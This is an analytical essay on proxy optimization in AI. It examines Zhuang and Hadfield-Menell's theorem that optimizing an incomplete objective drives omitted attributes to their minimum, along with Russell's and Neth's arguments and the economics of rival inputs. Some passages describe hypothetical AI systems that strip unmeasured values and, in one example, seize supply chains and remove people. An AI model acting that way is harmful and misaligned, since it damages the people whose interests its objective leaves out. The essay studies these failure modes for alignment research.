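# Whether omitted attributes compete with proxy attributes for the same resources

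## Proxies, omitted attributes and shared resources

An AI system usually pursues an objective that some person wrote down or found a way to measure, and that objective rarely covers everything the person values. According to a widely repeated argument in AI safety, a system that optimizes hard enough will take resources away from whatever its objective omits, until the omitted things fall to their lowest possible level. This argument depends on the often unstated premise that the things inside and outside the objective draw on the same limited resource, such as money, time, land or attention. If they don't, the system can increase one without reducing the other.

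Suppose a district judges a school by its test scores. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists this among the familiar cases in which people care about one thing, education, and measure a simpler one. Parents also want their children to leave school curious, for example, which no test measures. Whether curiosity falls as scores rise depends on how the school raises them. If the head teacher moves two hours a week from science projects to practice papers, curiosity will probably fall, because the hours in a week are limited. If the head teacher instead stops losing the first ten minutes of every lesson to a slow roll call, pupils can gain on the test without becoming less curious. A teacher who gets a class reading well may raise both scores and curiosity. The district would see the same rise in scores in all three cases. Economists and education researchers have studied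 which of these things schools actually do under pressure.

A social media feed that ranks posts by expected clicks raises the same problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), which gave the argument its best-known formal model, uses the example of a feed with four valued features: advertising revenue (watch-time or clicks), engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are difficult, and community well-being is extremely hard. In the example, the four compete because users have finite attention and the screen has finite space. A lurid headline in the top slot does keep a thoughtful post out of it. But an engineer who repairs broken links would also raise clicks, without displacing any worthwhile post. Only evidence from real recommender systems can show how much of the work of ranking involves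 such competition.

### A two-attribute example

An *attribute* is a feature of the world that people value and that can be higher or lower. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives examples as abstract as happiness and as concrete as the number of cats. *True utility* is the value of a state of the world when every attribute counts. The *proxy objective* is what the system optimizes, and it refers to only some of the valued attributes. The attributes it includes are *proxy attributes*, and the ones it leaves out are *omitted attributes*. The argument about stripped resources concerns omission, but proxies can fail in other ways too. Neth points out that a proxy may include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, or may track something that people do not value but that tends to accompany what they do value.

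Now suppose the school has ten hours a week to divide between two activities. Each hour of test practice adds one unit of score, x, and each hour of project work adds one unit of curiosity, y. The *feasible set*, meaning all the combinations of attribute levels that the agent can bring about, is every nonnegative pair (x, y) with x + y ≤ 10. The *frontier* is the line x + y = 10, where neither attribute can rise unless the other falls. Below the line there is *slack*, meaning one attribute can rise without the other falling. Let true utility be the product xy, so that a school with no curiosity has zero utility however high its scores are. The proxy objective is x alone.

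| Point on the path | x (score) | y (curiosity) | Unused hours | True utility (xy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, inside the frontier | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slack used up | 6 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| Along the frontier | 7 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| | 8 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Proxy maximum | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system first fills its three idle hours with practice. Scores and true utility both double, while curiosity stays the same. Over this stretch alone, x looks like an excellent proxy. After (6, 4), each extra unit of score takes an hour from projects, and true utility falls to zero.

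A system that maximizes x completely ends at (10, 0) wherever it starts, so slack here changes only how it gets there. Slack doesn't guarantee that y is spared along the way, because the proxy objective gives no credit for y. A careless system could let the projects lapse while there were still unused hours.

The *marginal rate of transformation* is how much of a proxy attribute the agent must give up to keep one more unit of an omitted attribute as it moves along the frontier. In the school example, it is one for one everywhere on the frontier. Economists developed these ideas for ordinary choices, and CORE Econ's *Unit 3 Doing the best you can*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, works through the case of Karim, who earns €30 an hour and values both spending and free time. On the frontier, an extra hour of free time costs Karim €30 of spending. A day with 18 hours of free time and only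 €70 of spending is well inside the frontier, because six hours of work pay €180 and Karim could spend €110 more without giving up any free time.

The rate often varies along the frontier. *Production of More Than One Product*, a chapter on farm economics, gives figures for a farmer who splits ten units of input between corn and soybeans. With all ten units on corn, the farmer gets 136 bushels of corn and no soybeans. Moving one unit to soybeans loses one bushel of corn and adds ten of soybeans. At the other end, moving the last unit out of corn reduces the corn yield by 45 bushels and adds only one bushel of soybeans. A system that counted only corn would give up those first ten bushels of soybeans to gain one of corn. A complete maximizer would therefore strip the omitted attribute at any positive rate, however small the rate. The size of the rate matters to the people deciding whether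 protecting the soybeans is worth the lost corn.

A fall in the omitted attribute does not always lower true utility. Neth shows this with a curved frontier, 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, again with neither attribute below zero, and with true utility equal to x + y. Maximizing x drives the omitted attribute y to zero and x to about 4.25 from any starting point. True utility therefore rises slightly if it started at 4, at the point (2, 2), but falls if it started at 6, at (3, 3). Whether optimization does harm thus depends partly on the initial level of true utility.

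Two attributes that usually go together can still compete for the same resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between a measure and a target in some reference setting does not establish that maximizing the measure will maximize the target. The school example shows one reason. Suppose one school has ten hours and is at (5, 5), while another has sixteen and is at (8, 8). Scores and curiosity are both higher at the second school, but an extra hour of practice at either school still takes an hour away from projects.

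### Russell's remark about extreme values

Stuart Russell (2014) described the underlying intuition in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short comment for Edge.org that others have since quoted. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which a wish comes true exactly as worded.

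Taken purely as mathematics, the remark needs a further condition. If the school gives practice and projects separate timetables of ten hours each, the feasible set becomes a square, with x and y each free to run from 0 to 10. The best x is 10 and every value of y is equally good, so the objective doesn't push y towards an extreme, and y can keep its previous value.

The website If Anyone Builds It, in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, quotes Russell's sentence and appeals to the fundamental theorem of linear programming. By that theorem, if a linear objective has a maximum over a region with straight edges and corners, at least one corner attains it. In the triangle x + y ≤ 10, only the corner (10, 0) maximizes x. In the square, every point on the edge from (10, 0) to (10, 10) maximizes x. The theorem holds for both shapes, but maximizing x determines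 y only in the triangle.

Optimization drives an omitted attribute y to an extreme only if changing y makes more of the objective x possible. Whether it does depends on the highest x the system could reach at each level of y. If that maximum falls as y rises, optimization pushes y down. If the maximum rises with y, optimization pushes y up, which is also an extreme, though few people would complain about it. If the maximum is the same at every level of y, optimization doesn't push y in either direction. Russell's claim that omitted attributes "often" go to extremes is consistent with all three cases.

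The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, explains the link in its summary of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work. People care about many attributes and would probably forget some if they tried to list them. Improving an attribute usually takes resources, and getting more resources often means sacrifices somewhere else. So a system that optimizes the listed attributes will do badly on the others. Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, reads Russell's remark in the same way: the system takes the resources that were serving the forgotten attribute and uses them elsewhere. The conclusion doesn't follow without the step about resources, and most of the disagreement is over the hedges in that step ("usually", "often").

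How much the objective demands also matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's remark, calls it "not immediately obvious" and gives the example of an AI that builds widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient methods 15, and taking over the world 10^60. A system told to maximize output has a use for the whole world, but one told to make 15 widgets seems able to use the efficient method and leave everything else alone.

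The reply then undercuts much of this reassurance. Suppose the system's score is −(v − 15)², where v is output. Its expected score is −var(v) − (E(v) − 15)², so the system gains by making output steadier as well as by averaging 15. In a world full of accidents, steadier output could mean building excess capacity, seizing supply chains and removing people who might get in the way. A modest target therefore does not remove the danger by itself. Still, the harm here comes from the system taking control of things that other people need. Without some such link between the target and the omitted attributes, pursuing the target would not harm them.

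### Four relations between a proxy attribute and an omitted one

A proxy attribute and an omitted attribute may share a limited resource. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget for ingredients. Better ingredients please the customers but leave money for fewer meals, so meals served and customer satisfaction compete. The agent's objective includes both attributes and rises with each, but it may still peak when the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely. Leaving satisfaction out of the objective makes that outcome easier to reach.

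Omitted and proxy attributes may be products of a single process. *Production of More Than One Product* repeats the standard farm example of beef and hides. Each animal yields one hide, so a farmer who thinks only about beef still produces hides.

A proxy and an omitted attribute may have no connection. A navigation app that cuts a driver's travel time does not change the driver's taste in music. Clean examples are surprisingly hard to find, at least on farms. In the same chapter, a flock of chickens uses labour that would otherwise go to waste, but the chickens also eat feed.

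Pursuing one attribute may also damage the other as a side effect, without either taking a resource from the other. A steelworks that pours waste into a river kills the fish, although fish don't use ore or furnaces. Beattie, Thompson and Boehlje (1974) argued that the economics of farms with several products applies to any firm with several products, including firms that degrade the environment. AI safety researchers use "negative side effects" more broadly. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's summary, the phrase covers cases where designers leave out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to be important, which a shared budget could also produce.

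Two attributes can be related in more than one of these ways. Farmers rotate legumes with grain because legumes raise the grain harvest in alternate years, but a field planted with legumes grows no grain that season, and it is not clear that the rotation yields more in total over several years. Test scores and curiosity compete for hours in the timetable, but a good reading lesson produces both, and a testing regime that frightens children can damage their curiosity without reducing the time spent on it.

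## The resource constraint in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model, every attribute competes with every other for resources. The model therefore excludes attributes that are produced together, such as beef and hides, and attributes that the available choices can't affect, such as a driver's taste in music in a route-planning problem. All of the competition comes from the cost function C, so the theorems apply only where the assumptions about C hold.

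### States, costs and the proxy

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s1, ..., sL), one for each attribute that people care about. True utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound, b_i. A state is feasible if no attribute is below its bound and C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. For the school with ten hours to divide, C(x, y) = x + y − 10 and both lower bounds are zero. C is negative when some hours are unused and zero on the frontier, where all ten are used.

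The designer picks J of the L attributes (J < L) and writes a proxy objective that strictly increases with each of them and does not depend on the rest. The system then moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states. In the long run, the proxy objective reaches its highest feasible value or, if there is none, grows without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the system as a black box and assume nothing else about the path, so the system may even waste omitted attributes along the way.

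Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe C as a physical constraint that forces trade-offs between attributes. The supplement to an earlier version, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), makes the milder claim that the constraint "may prevent all attributes from concurrently being increased indefinitely". Almost anyone would accept that about a finite world, but it doesn't imply trade-offs. The school with separate timetables can't raise scores and curiosity forever either, even though neither takes anything from the other.

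The model has no variable for money, time or attention. "Resources" is an informal term for the constraint C. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to clarify the word, but it is still in quotation marks in the published text.

### Theorem 1, step by step

If the system's path converges to a state s*, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state (Theorem 1). The proof is by contradiction.

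1. Suppose that some omitted attribute k is above its lower bound in s*. Lower it by a small amount ε, so that it stays above the bound.
2. C rises strictly with attribute k, so lowering k makes C strictly smaller. C was at most zero before, so it is now below zero, and there is slack.
3. The proxy objective keeps its old value, because it ignores k.
4. C is continuous, so some proxy attribute j can rise by a small amount δ before C climbs above zero. The resulting state is feasible.
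5. The proxy objective rises strictly with j, so its value is now higher than it was in s*. But s* already had the highest feasible value, which is a contradiction.

The proof needs C to be strictly increasing in step 2, and only in the omitted attribute. Step 4 needs only continuity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's printed proof combines the two steps and justifies the new state's feasibility by the fact that C is strictly increasing. The longer version in Neth's paper separates them, which makes it easier to see what would have to be false for the conclusion to fail.

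The proof does not use true utility, so the theorem does not establish whether the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it "may not even be suboptimal". The theorem also does not establish how soon the omitted attributes reach their bounds. Neth points out that this would require further assumptions about the path.

A strictly increasing constraint function C doesn't by itself make resources scarce. For example, C(x, y) = −e^(−x) − e^(−y) strictly increases in both attributes but is always below zero, so every state above the lower bounds is feasible. A system that maximizes x can keep increasing it forever, so its path never converges and Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

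One reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper paraphrased Theorem 1 as the claim that if moving in some direction always increases what an agent can gain in other directions, an optimal agent will go as far as possible in that direction. Put that way, the theorem does sound close to a restatement of its premises. The reviewer thought that the strict-increase assumptions were "doing a lot of work" and that a hasty reader could overestimate the results. The summary of the reviews that accompanied the paper's acceptance was more favorable, and welcomed work that turns "accepted lore" into formal results. Formalizing the lore has at least made it possible to identify which premise to check.

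### Two assumptions inside the cost function

C combines the claim that lowering any omitted attribute frees resources with the claim that the system can spend those resources on any proxy attribute. Either claim can fail on its own. A town that paints its bus shelters an ugly colour saves nothing if all colours of paint cost the same. A town that closes a library saves money, but can't spend it on mending roads if it came from a bequest that allows no other use. Lowering the omitted attribute does nothing for the proxy attribute in either town, but the reasons differ, and a single number C can't represent that difference.

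Separate budgets give a clean counterexample to Theorem 1 once the strict-increase assumption goes. Let

C(s1, s2) = max(s1 − 5, s2 − 5),

with both lower bounds at zero and s1 as the proxy. A state is feasible when neither attribute exceeds 5, so the feasible set is a square. A system that starts at (2, 4) can raise s1 to 5 and stop at (5, 4). No feasible state has a higher s1. The path has settled, and s2 is still 4, nowhere near its lower bound. Step 2 of the proof is the one that breaks: lowering s2 from 4 to 3 leaves C at zero, no slack appears, and s1 has no room to rise.

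The strict-increase assumption rules out the square, whatever formula is used for C. Any continuous function that describes the square must be positive wherever s1 is above 5, and at most zero at (5, 3) and (5, 4). By continuity, it must then be exactly zero at both points, so it doesn't increase as s2 goes from 3 to 4.

A black-box system might still end at (5, 0), which scores just as well as (5, 4). Later in their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this waste by assuming an *efficient* system. Such a system never moves to a state if another feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy, keeps every attribute at least as close to its starting level, and keeps at least one closer. In the square, efficiency preserves the omitted attribute, because an efficient system that starts at (2, 4) and maximizes s1 has to stop at (5, 4). In the school example, efficiency only delays the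 loss. An efficient system that starts at (3, 4) uses up the three idle hours first, then takes all the time from the projects.

A very small change breaks the counterexample, though. Suppose each attribute also draws slightly on the other's budget, so that C = max(s1 + 0.01·s2, s2 + 0.01·s1) − 5. This function rises strictly with both attributes, so Theorem 1 applies in full. The system can raise s1 to 4.96 when s2 is 4, and to 5 when s2 is zero. A complete maximizer would therefore give up all four units of s2 for 0.04 more of s1. The theorem applies however weak this incentive is, but a system that searches roughly or stops early might never find so small a gain.

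The theorem also holds under weaker assumptions than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make. The freed resources need to be useful for only one proxy attribute, and there doesn't have to be a single budget for the whole world. It is enough that, wherever the system might settle with an omitted attribute above its bound, it could raise some proxy attribute a little by lowering the omitted one a little. Someone applying the theorem to a real deployment would have to show that this condition holds, and it can hold for one omitted attribute but not for another in the same system.

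Forum readers have also objected to the constraint. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a good measure to fail once it becomes a target, called the stripping of omitted attributes "extremely unsurprising, and perhaps misleading". The commenter argued that the cost assumption seemed to rule out positive-sum changes, which are clearly possible for the things people care about. Taken literally, this objection is too strong, because two attributes can rise together inside the frontier. The school can go from (3, 4) to (4, 5), for example, which raises C only from −3 to −1. The objection does hold on the frontier, where every gain comes at the expense of something else. Because C never changes, the model also excludes the discovery of better ways to teach.

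### How large the loss can be

Whether stripping an attribute is a nuisance or a disaster depends on how low it can go and how much people mind. Suppose two attributes share a budget, s1 + s2 ≤ 10, and true utility is

U = −e^(−s1) − e^(−s2).

Under this function, extra units of a plentiful attribute add almost nothing, while each further unit lost from a scarce one lowers U by more. The best feasible state is (5, 5), where U is about −0.013. If the proxy is s1 alone, the system ends with s2 at its lower bound and the remaining resources in s1.

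| Lower bound on s2 | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | −1.00 |
| −2 | (12, −2) | −7.39 |
| −5 | (15, −5) | −148 |
| −10 | (20, −10) | −22,026 |

With the bound at −5, utility falls by about 1 over the first half of the path from (5, 5) and by about 147 over the second half. The proxy objective rises at a constant rate along the whole path.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this kind of imbalance with the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which is the rate at which U rises with the attribute divided by the rate at which C rises with it. Roughly, it is how much U would rise if one more unit of resources went to that attribute. At (5, 5) the two sensitivities are equal. At (15, −5) the sensitivity of s2 is about 485 million times that of s1, but the system still has no incentive to move resources back to s2.

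Their Theorem 2 identifies when losses like this have no limit. Call optimization *u-costly* if, in the long run, any path that maximizes the proxy takes true utility down to u or lower. The theorem connects this to the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u},

which contains the states that satisfy the cost constraint and are worth at least u. The lower bounds play no part in it. The condition is that this set is compact for every number u. In this setting a compact set is one that includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. In words, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction ends up somewhere impossible or somewhere worse than u.

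Theorem 2 states that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy objective of the kind described above and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the lower bound on k is below B. In the example, if u = −100, then B is about −4.6, since e^4.6 is roughly 100.

The argument from compactness to harm reuses the exchange in Theorem 1. If any feasible states are worth at least u, compactness ensures that one of them has the highest proxy value in that group. If attribute k is above its lower bound in that state, the system can lower it slightly and raise a proxy attribute slightly. This raises the proxy value above the maximum for states worth at least u, so a system that approaches the highest overall proxy value must eventually leave those states and stay out. Without strict increase, the exchange might be impossible here too.

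Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that together guarantee compactness. Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero. U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. C rises with every attribute at or above some fixed positive rate. The exponential example meets all of these conditions. A reviewer objected that additive terms were "an incredibly strong assumption". For C, additivity means that having more of one attribute can never reduce the resources needed to produce another. Theorems 1 and 2 don't require additivity.

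The contrast with *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows how much the shared cost contributes. The post treats a proxy as the sum of true utility and an independent error, and optimization as selection for a high total. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of true utility, very strong selection picks out errors, and expected true utility falls only to what it would have been with no selection. An author comment under the post says that unlimited losses would have required some dependence between the error and true utility. It credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, among others, with having already formalized that case, in which an AI would "use the atoms for something else". In the 2020 model, C provides the dependence, because raising the proxy far enough requires taking resources from the attributes it omits.

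### The content-recommendation example

For the social media feed, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define true utility as the sum of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. To model limited attention and screen space, they require the squares of these four levels to add up to at most 100. True utility is highest when every attribute is at 5, which uses the whole budget (4 × 5² = 100) and gives a true utility of 20.

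Now suppose the proxy is the equally weighted sum of revenue and engagement quality, and the attributes have lower bounds of zero. The system reduces diversity and well-being to zero and raises the two proxy attributes to about 7.07 each, so the proxy and true utility are both 14.14. The table shows how much lower the proxy would be if the omitted attributes were held at higher levels.

| Each omitted attribute | Each proxy attribute | Proxy value | Proxy lost | True utility |
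|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 0% | 14.14 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 14.00 | 1.0% | 16.00 |
| 2 | 6.78 | 13.56 | 4.1% | 17.56 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 12.81 | 9.4% | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 29.3% | 20.00 |

Adding the first unit of both diversity and well-being lowers the company's proxy by one per cent and recovers almost a third of the lost utility. This is because the budget an attribute uses is the square of its level. An attribute at level 1 uses one unit of the budget, and raising an attribute from 4 to 5 uses nine more. The marginal rate of transformation is therefore close to zero when the omitted attributes have almost disappeared. A designer who could impose even a crude minimum on them would lose very little of the proxy, but without that minimum the system would still give them up to gain the one per cent.

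The net change in true utility also depends on where the feed starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that it begins with a chronological or random ranking, which is high in diversity and well-being. In their simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and every possible pair of proxy attributes ends in a net loss. With the proxy attributes listed first, a feed that starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) has a true utility of 18 and loses nearly four units by the end, while one that starts at (2, 2, 4, 4) has a true utility of 12 and gains about two.

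The example doesn't quite meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does and explain the losses that way. The compactness condition holds, since the states that satisfy the constraint form a ball of radius 10. But the theorem also assumes that C is strictly increasing everywhere, and this cost function squares each attribute, so below zero it falls as an attribute rises. Unlimited loss therefore doesn't follow. If the lower bounds were −50, the system would still stop with diversity and well-being at zero, because pushing them further down would use up budget instead of freeing it. True utility would stay at 14.14 however low the bounds were.

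It would be easy to write a cost function that keeps increasing with an attribute when the attribute is below zero, but harder to say what the function meant. Someone would have to explain which resource a feed saves when community well-being goes from bad to worse, and how the feed could use that resource to get more clicks.

The remedies in the paper depend on the same constraint. If the system can hold every omitted attribute at its initial level, any gain in a suitably weighted proxy is a gain in true utility. For the feed that starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), revenue and engagement quality would rise to about 3.74 each, and true utility would reach 19.48, which is close to the optimum. A reviewer of the paper doubted that holding attributes constant is always desirable and gave the example of a growing tree, which a system would have to keep cutting back to keep it at the same height.

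Another remedy is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals, so that it always covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity. The same reviewer pointed out that computing sensitivities requires both true utility and C. Anyone who knew true utility could use it as the objective. C, which describes how attributes trade off, seemed hard to find out in a complex environment. That difficulty also affects the original argument, since people who don't know C can't be sure that it is strictly increasing.

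### Neth's balance conditions

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation of why proxies do harm. Compactness is too weak in one respect, because Theorem 2 describes what would happen if lower bounds were low enough, and actual bounds may not be. On Neth's curved frontier, 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, maximizing x left anyone who started at (2, 2) slightly better off, but only because y could not fall below zero. If the bound were −10, the system would lower y to −10, raise x by only 0.07 more and finish at a true utility of about −5.7. Compactness holds in both cases because its definition ignores the bounds, so no one can use it to determine which case they are in.

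Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower bound. If no state is worth less than some number u, then the set of states worth at least u includes every state. The part of that set satisfying C(s) ≤ 0 is unbounded, since lowering an attribute never breaks the cost constraint. Yet proxies can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's example replaces the utility function x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which lies between 0 and 1. This change removes only compactness. Every state is ranked exactly as before, and maximizing x still leads to a corner worth about 0.986, when the best state is worth about 0.999.

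*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports Neth on this point from a different direction. It derives catastrophic outcomes even though true reward stays between −1 and 1 and there is no cost function. In its setting, a highly capable agent seeks the outcome its proxy ranks highest among those it can bring about. Most outcomes are nearly worthless, and learning the value of one reveals nothing about the others. Unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants, the agent does far worse than it would by acting randomly. The proxy needs that much information because any particular good outcome will probably be unattainable, so it must identify a great many alternatives.

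Marklund and colleagues think it is unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. Their own result doesn't depend on shared resources, so it would hold even if C described the world wrongly. It assumes instead that the values of different outcomes are independent, and they relax this only to allow groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value.

Neth proposes two conditions, in place of compactness, on how much the omitted attributes matter. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, a system that maximizes the proxy then misses the best state. *Actual Balance* is a stronger condition about the status quo. It holds if some omitted attribute is now above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than the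 present one. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

The school example satisfies both conditions. Its best state is (5, 5), where curiosity is well above zero. True utility is 12 at (3, 4), and moving from there to any state without curiosity reduces it to zero, whatever the scores are.

These conditions also require less precision about value. Rescaling utility can remove compactness without changing the ranking of any states, as the squeezed function shows. Actual Balance still holds after any rescaling that keeps the ranking, and Minimal Balance requires agreement only about which states are best. The conditions are therefore easier to apply to something like education, where few people would defend an exact numerical scale.

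Actual Balance is sufficient for harm, but harm can occur without it. In the recommendation example, a feed that lacks either community well-being or diversity can still reach a true utility of 17.32 if the other three attributes share the budget equally. So Actual Balance holds only if the feed starts above 17.32. A feed that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true utility of 16, fails the condition, but optimizing the proxy still lowers its true utility to 14.14. This happens because the condition compares the starting state with the best state that lacks one omitted attribute, while optimization leads to a state that lacks both.

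Neither balance condition removes the need for the resource assumption. The conditions support the premise that it would be bad for omitted attributes to reach their minimum. Neth also needs the premise that a system will drive them there, and for this he relies on Theorem 1, which assumes strictly increasing cost. This second premise can fail when attributes have separate budgets. In the earlier square example, neither attribute can exceed 5 and true utility is s1 + s2. Suppose the starting state is (2, 4). The best state is (5, 5), so Minimal Balance holds. The starting state is worth 6 and no state with s2 at zero is worth more than 5, so Actual Balance holds too. Yet an efficient system that maximizes s1 moves to (5, 4), which raises true utility from 6 to 9.

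Neth makes the same assumption in an informal defence of Minimal Balance, comparing attributes to people bargaining over how to divide fixed resources. They would have nothing to divide if each had a separate budget. Neth suggests that no reasonable settlement would leave the unrepresented parties with nothing.

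## Rival and nonrival inputs

Neth's comparison with people bargaining over fixed resources applies only to things that one party has at another's expense. Economists call a slice of bread *rival* because two people can't both eat it, and a recipe *nonrival* because they can both bake from it. When two attributes depend on the same input, they compete for it only if it is rival.

### Rivalry and excludability

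Paul Samuelson gave the idea its modern form in a 1954 paper on public spending. He defined a "collective consumption good" as one for which each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. The paper contained no examples. According to Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson gave some a year later, probably in reply to critics, with bread as the private good and national defence and an outdoor circus as the public ones.

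Samuelson was thinking of many people consuming finished goods. The argument about proxies concerns one agent that uses inputs to produce several attributes, so rivalry between uses matters more than rivalry between people. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, applied the distinction to production. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. Romer writes output as F(A, X), where A is the nonrival inputs and X the rival ones. Doubling X alone doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).

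The same split applies to a school with ten hours to divide. Suppose a teaching method of quality A yields A units of score per hour of test practice and A units of curiosity per hour of project work. With h hours of practice,

x = A·h and y = A·(10 − h), so x + y = 10A.

The school can use the method fully in both activities at once, but it can spend each hour on only one. If A rises from 1 to 2, the school can achieve twice as much, though moving an hour still trades score for curiosity one for one. Sharing the method therefore doesn't stop the activities from competing for hours.

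Rivalry is easy to confuse with *excludability*, which is whether an owner can keep others from using something. Romer treats rivalry as depending only on technology, and excludability as depending on both technology and law. Program code is nonrival, but copyright or encryption can keep people from using it. Fish in the open sea are rival, because a fish one person catches is no longer available to others, but it is hard to stop anyone from fishing.

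Excludability matters to the argument about proxies mainly because access can cost money. Frischmann (2005), in a law review article on roads, lakes and other infrastructure, points out that intellectual property and technology can make information artificially scarce. Articles in a subscription database are still nonrival, because an agent that reads them leaves them intact for every other purpose. But the money for the subscription is rival, because it comes out of the same budget as everything else.

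### Congestion

The economist Stephen Enke objected in 1955 that most of what governments provide does not fit Samuelson's definition. Highways, hospitals and libraries serve a person better when other people stay away. Samuelson agreed, and replied that the two kinds of good were polar cases, so a good that isn't one kind need not be the other. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter on the theory that followed, concedes that strictly speaking no real good fits the pure definition.

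Frischmann describes the middle ground as goods with a finite but renewable capacity that many users can share, such as a road, a lake or a computer network. Additional users don't harm the others until use reaches a certain point, after which each new user does increasing harm. That point depends on the capacity, how fast it renews, the number of users and how much each one takes. Frischmann acknowledges that most economists would call even an empty road rival, since each car takes up some of its fixed capacity.

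A shared input has slack while it is uncongested. Suppose a translation service has a server that can do 100 units of work a second. Translating takes 60 units, checking the translations for mistakes takes 20, and 20 are idle. The service can translate a third more without reducing the capacity used for checking. After that, each additional unit used for translation leaves one less for checking.

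If customers never want more than 60 units of translation, the two tasks may share the server indefinitely. But if the proxy objective rewards every additional page and there is always another page to translate, a system that optimizes it will fill the server. An input that looks nonrival under today's load may therefore be rival under the load that optimization produces.

People can manage congestion by paying for more capacity or by restricting use. Frischmann's examples include adding lanes to a highway and keeping big trucks off it at rush hour, which burdens truck operators. The translation company could buy a second server or cap translation at 80 units. But some capacities don't expand, such as a lake's ability to break down waste.

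### Attributes and the inputs behind them

Practising honesty does not use it up. A shopkeeper who gives one customer the right change can be just as honest with the next. But checking a claim takes time and computation, which are rival inputs. So whether honesty competes with speed depends on whether being honest in a given case requires a rival input that speed also requires.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't separate the two levels, because its cost function C takes the attributes themselves as arguments. In their recommendation example, attention and screen space are rival inputs, and a more diverse selection of posts does need some of the slots. Community well-being takes up no slots itself because it depends on how the posts affect their readers, and a friendly post takes up as much of the screen as a cruel one. Yet under the constraint, a unit of well-being uses the same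 amount of resources as a unit of revenue.

That could still be a fair summary of the trade-offs if friendly posts get fewer clicks. But then the trade-offs would come from what people like to click on, and a larger screen might not help. Even a slot is rival only between posts, since a single post can be both profitable and worth reading.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of cinemas shows why it is useful to distinguish inputs from attributes. It argues, against a purely technological view, that rivalry depends partly on taste, because one viewer may mind company while another enjoys it. But a seat is rival regardless of taste, and the film is nonrival as long as nobody blocks the view. Taste determines how much of the attribute, enjoyment, these two inputs produce.

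### What an AI system uses

| Input | When one task uses it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Other tasks wait | Costs the other tasks nothing while processors are idle |
| Response length | Fewer words remain under a limit | One sentence can do two jobs |
| A user's attention | Other content loses those minutes | Renews daily, but nobody can store it |
| Money | It is gone | Buys most other rival inputs |
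| Land | Most other uses have to go elsewhere | Some uses can share, such as sheep and solar panels |
| Energy | It is no longer available for other work | Some machines leave heat that others can use |
| Trained weights | Other copies can run at the same time | Each running copy needs a processor |
| Knowledge | It stays available | Acquiring it takes time |
| Software | Others can use it too | A licence may cost money |
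| Stated rules | They still apply to every other case | Applying them takes processor time |

The first six inputs are rival, though some only at capacity, and the last four are nonrival. Romer contrasts a design with a person's ability to add. The ability is rival, because the person can't be in two places at once and training a second person costs as much as training the first. An AI system's ability to add is closer to a design. It depends on *trained weights*, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it responds. A company can copy the weights to a second machine for a trivial fraction of what the training cost, and only the machines are rival. A tendency to answer truthfully that is already in the weights may need no additional input when the model runs, while a separate fact-checking routine needs processor time each time it runs.

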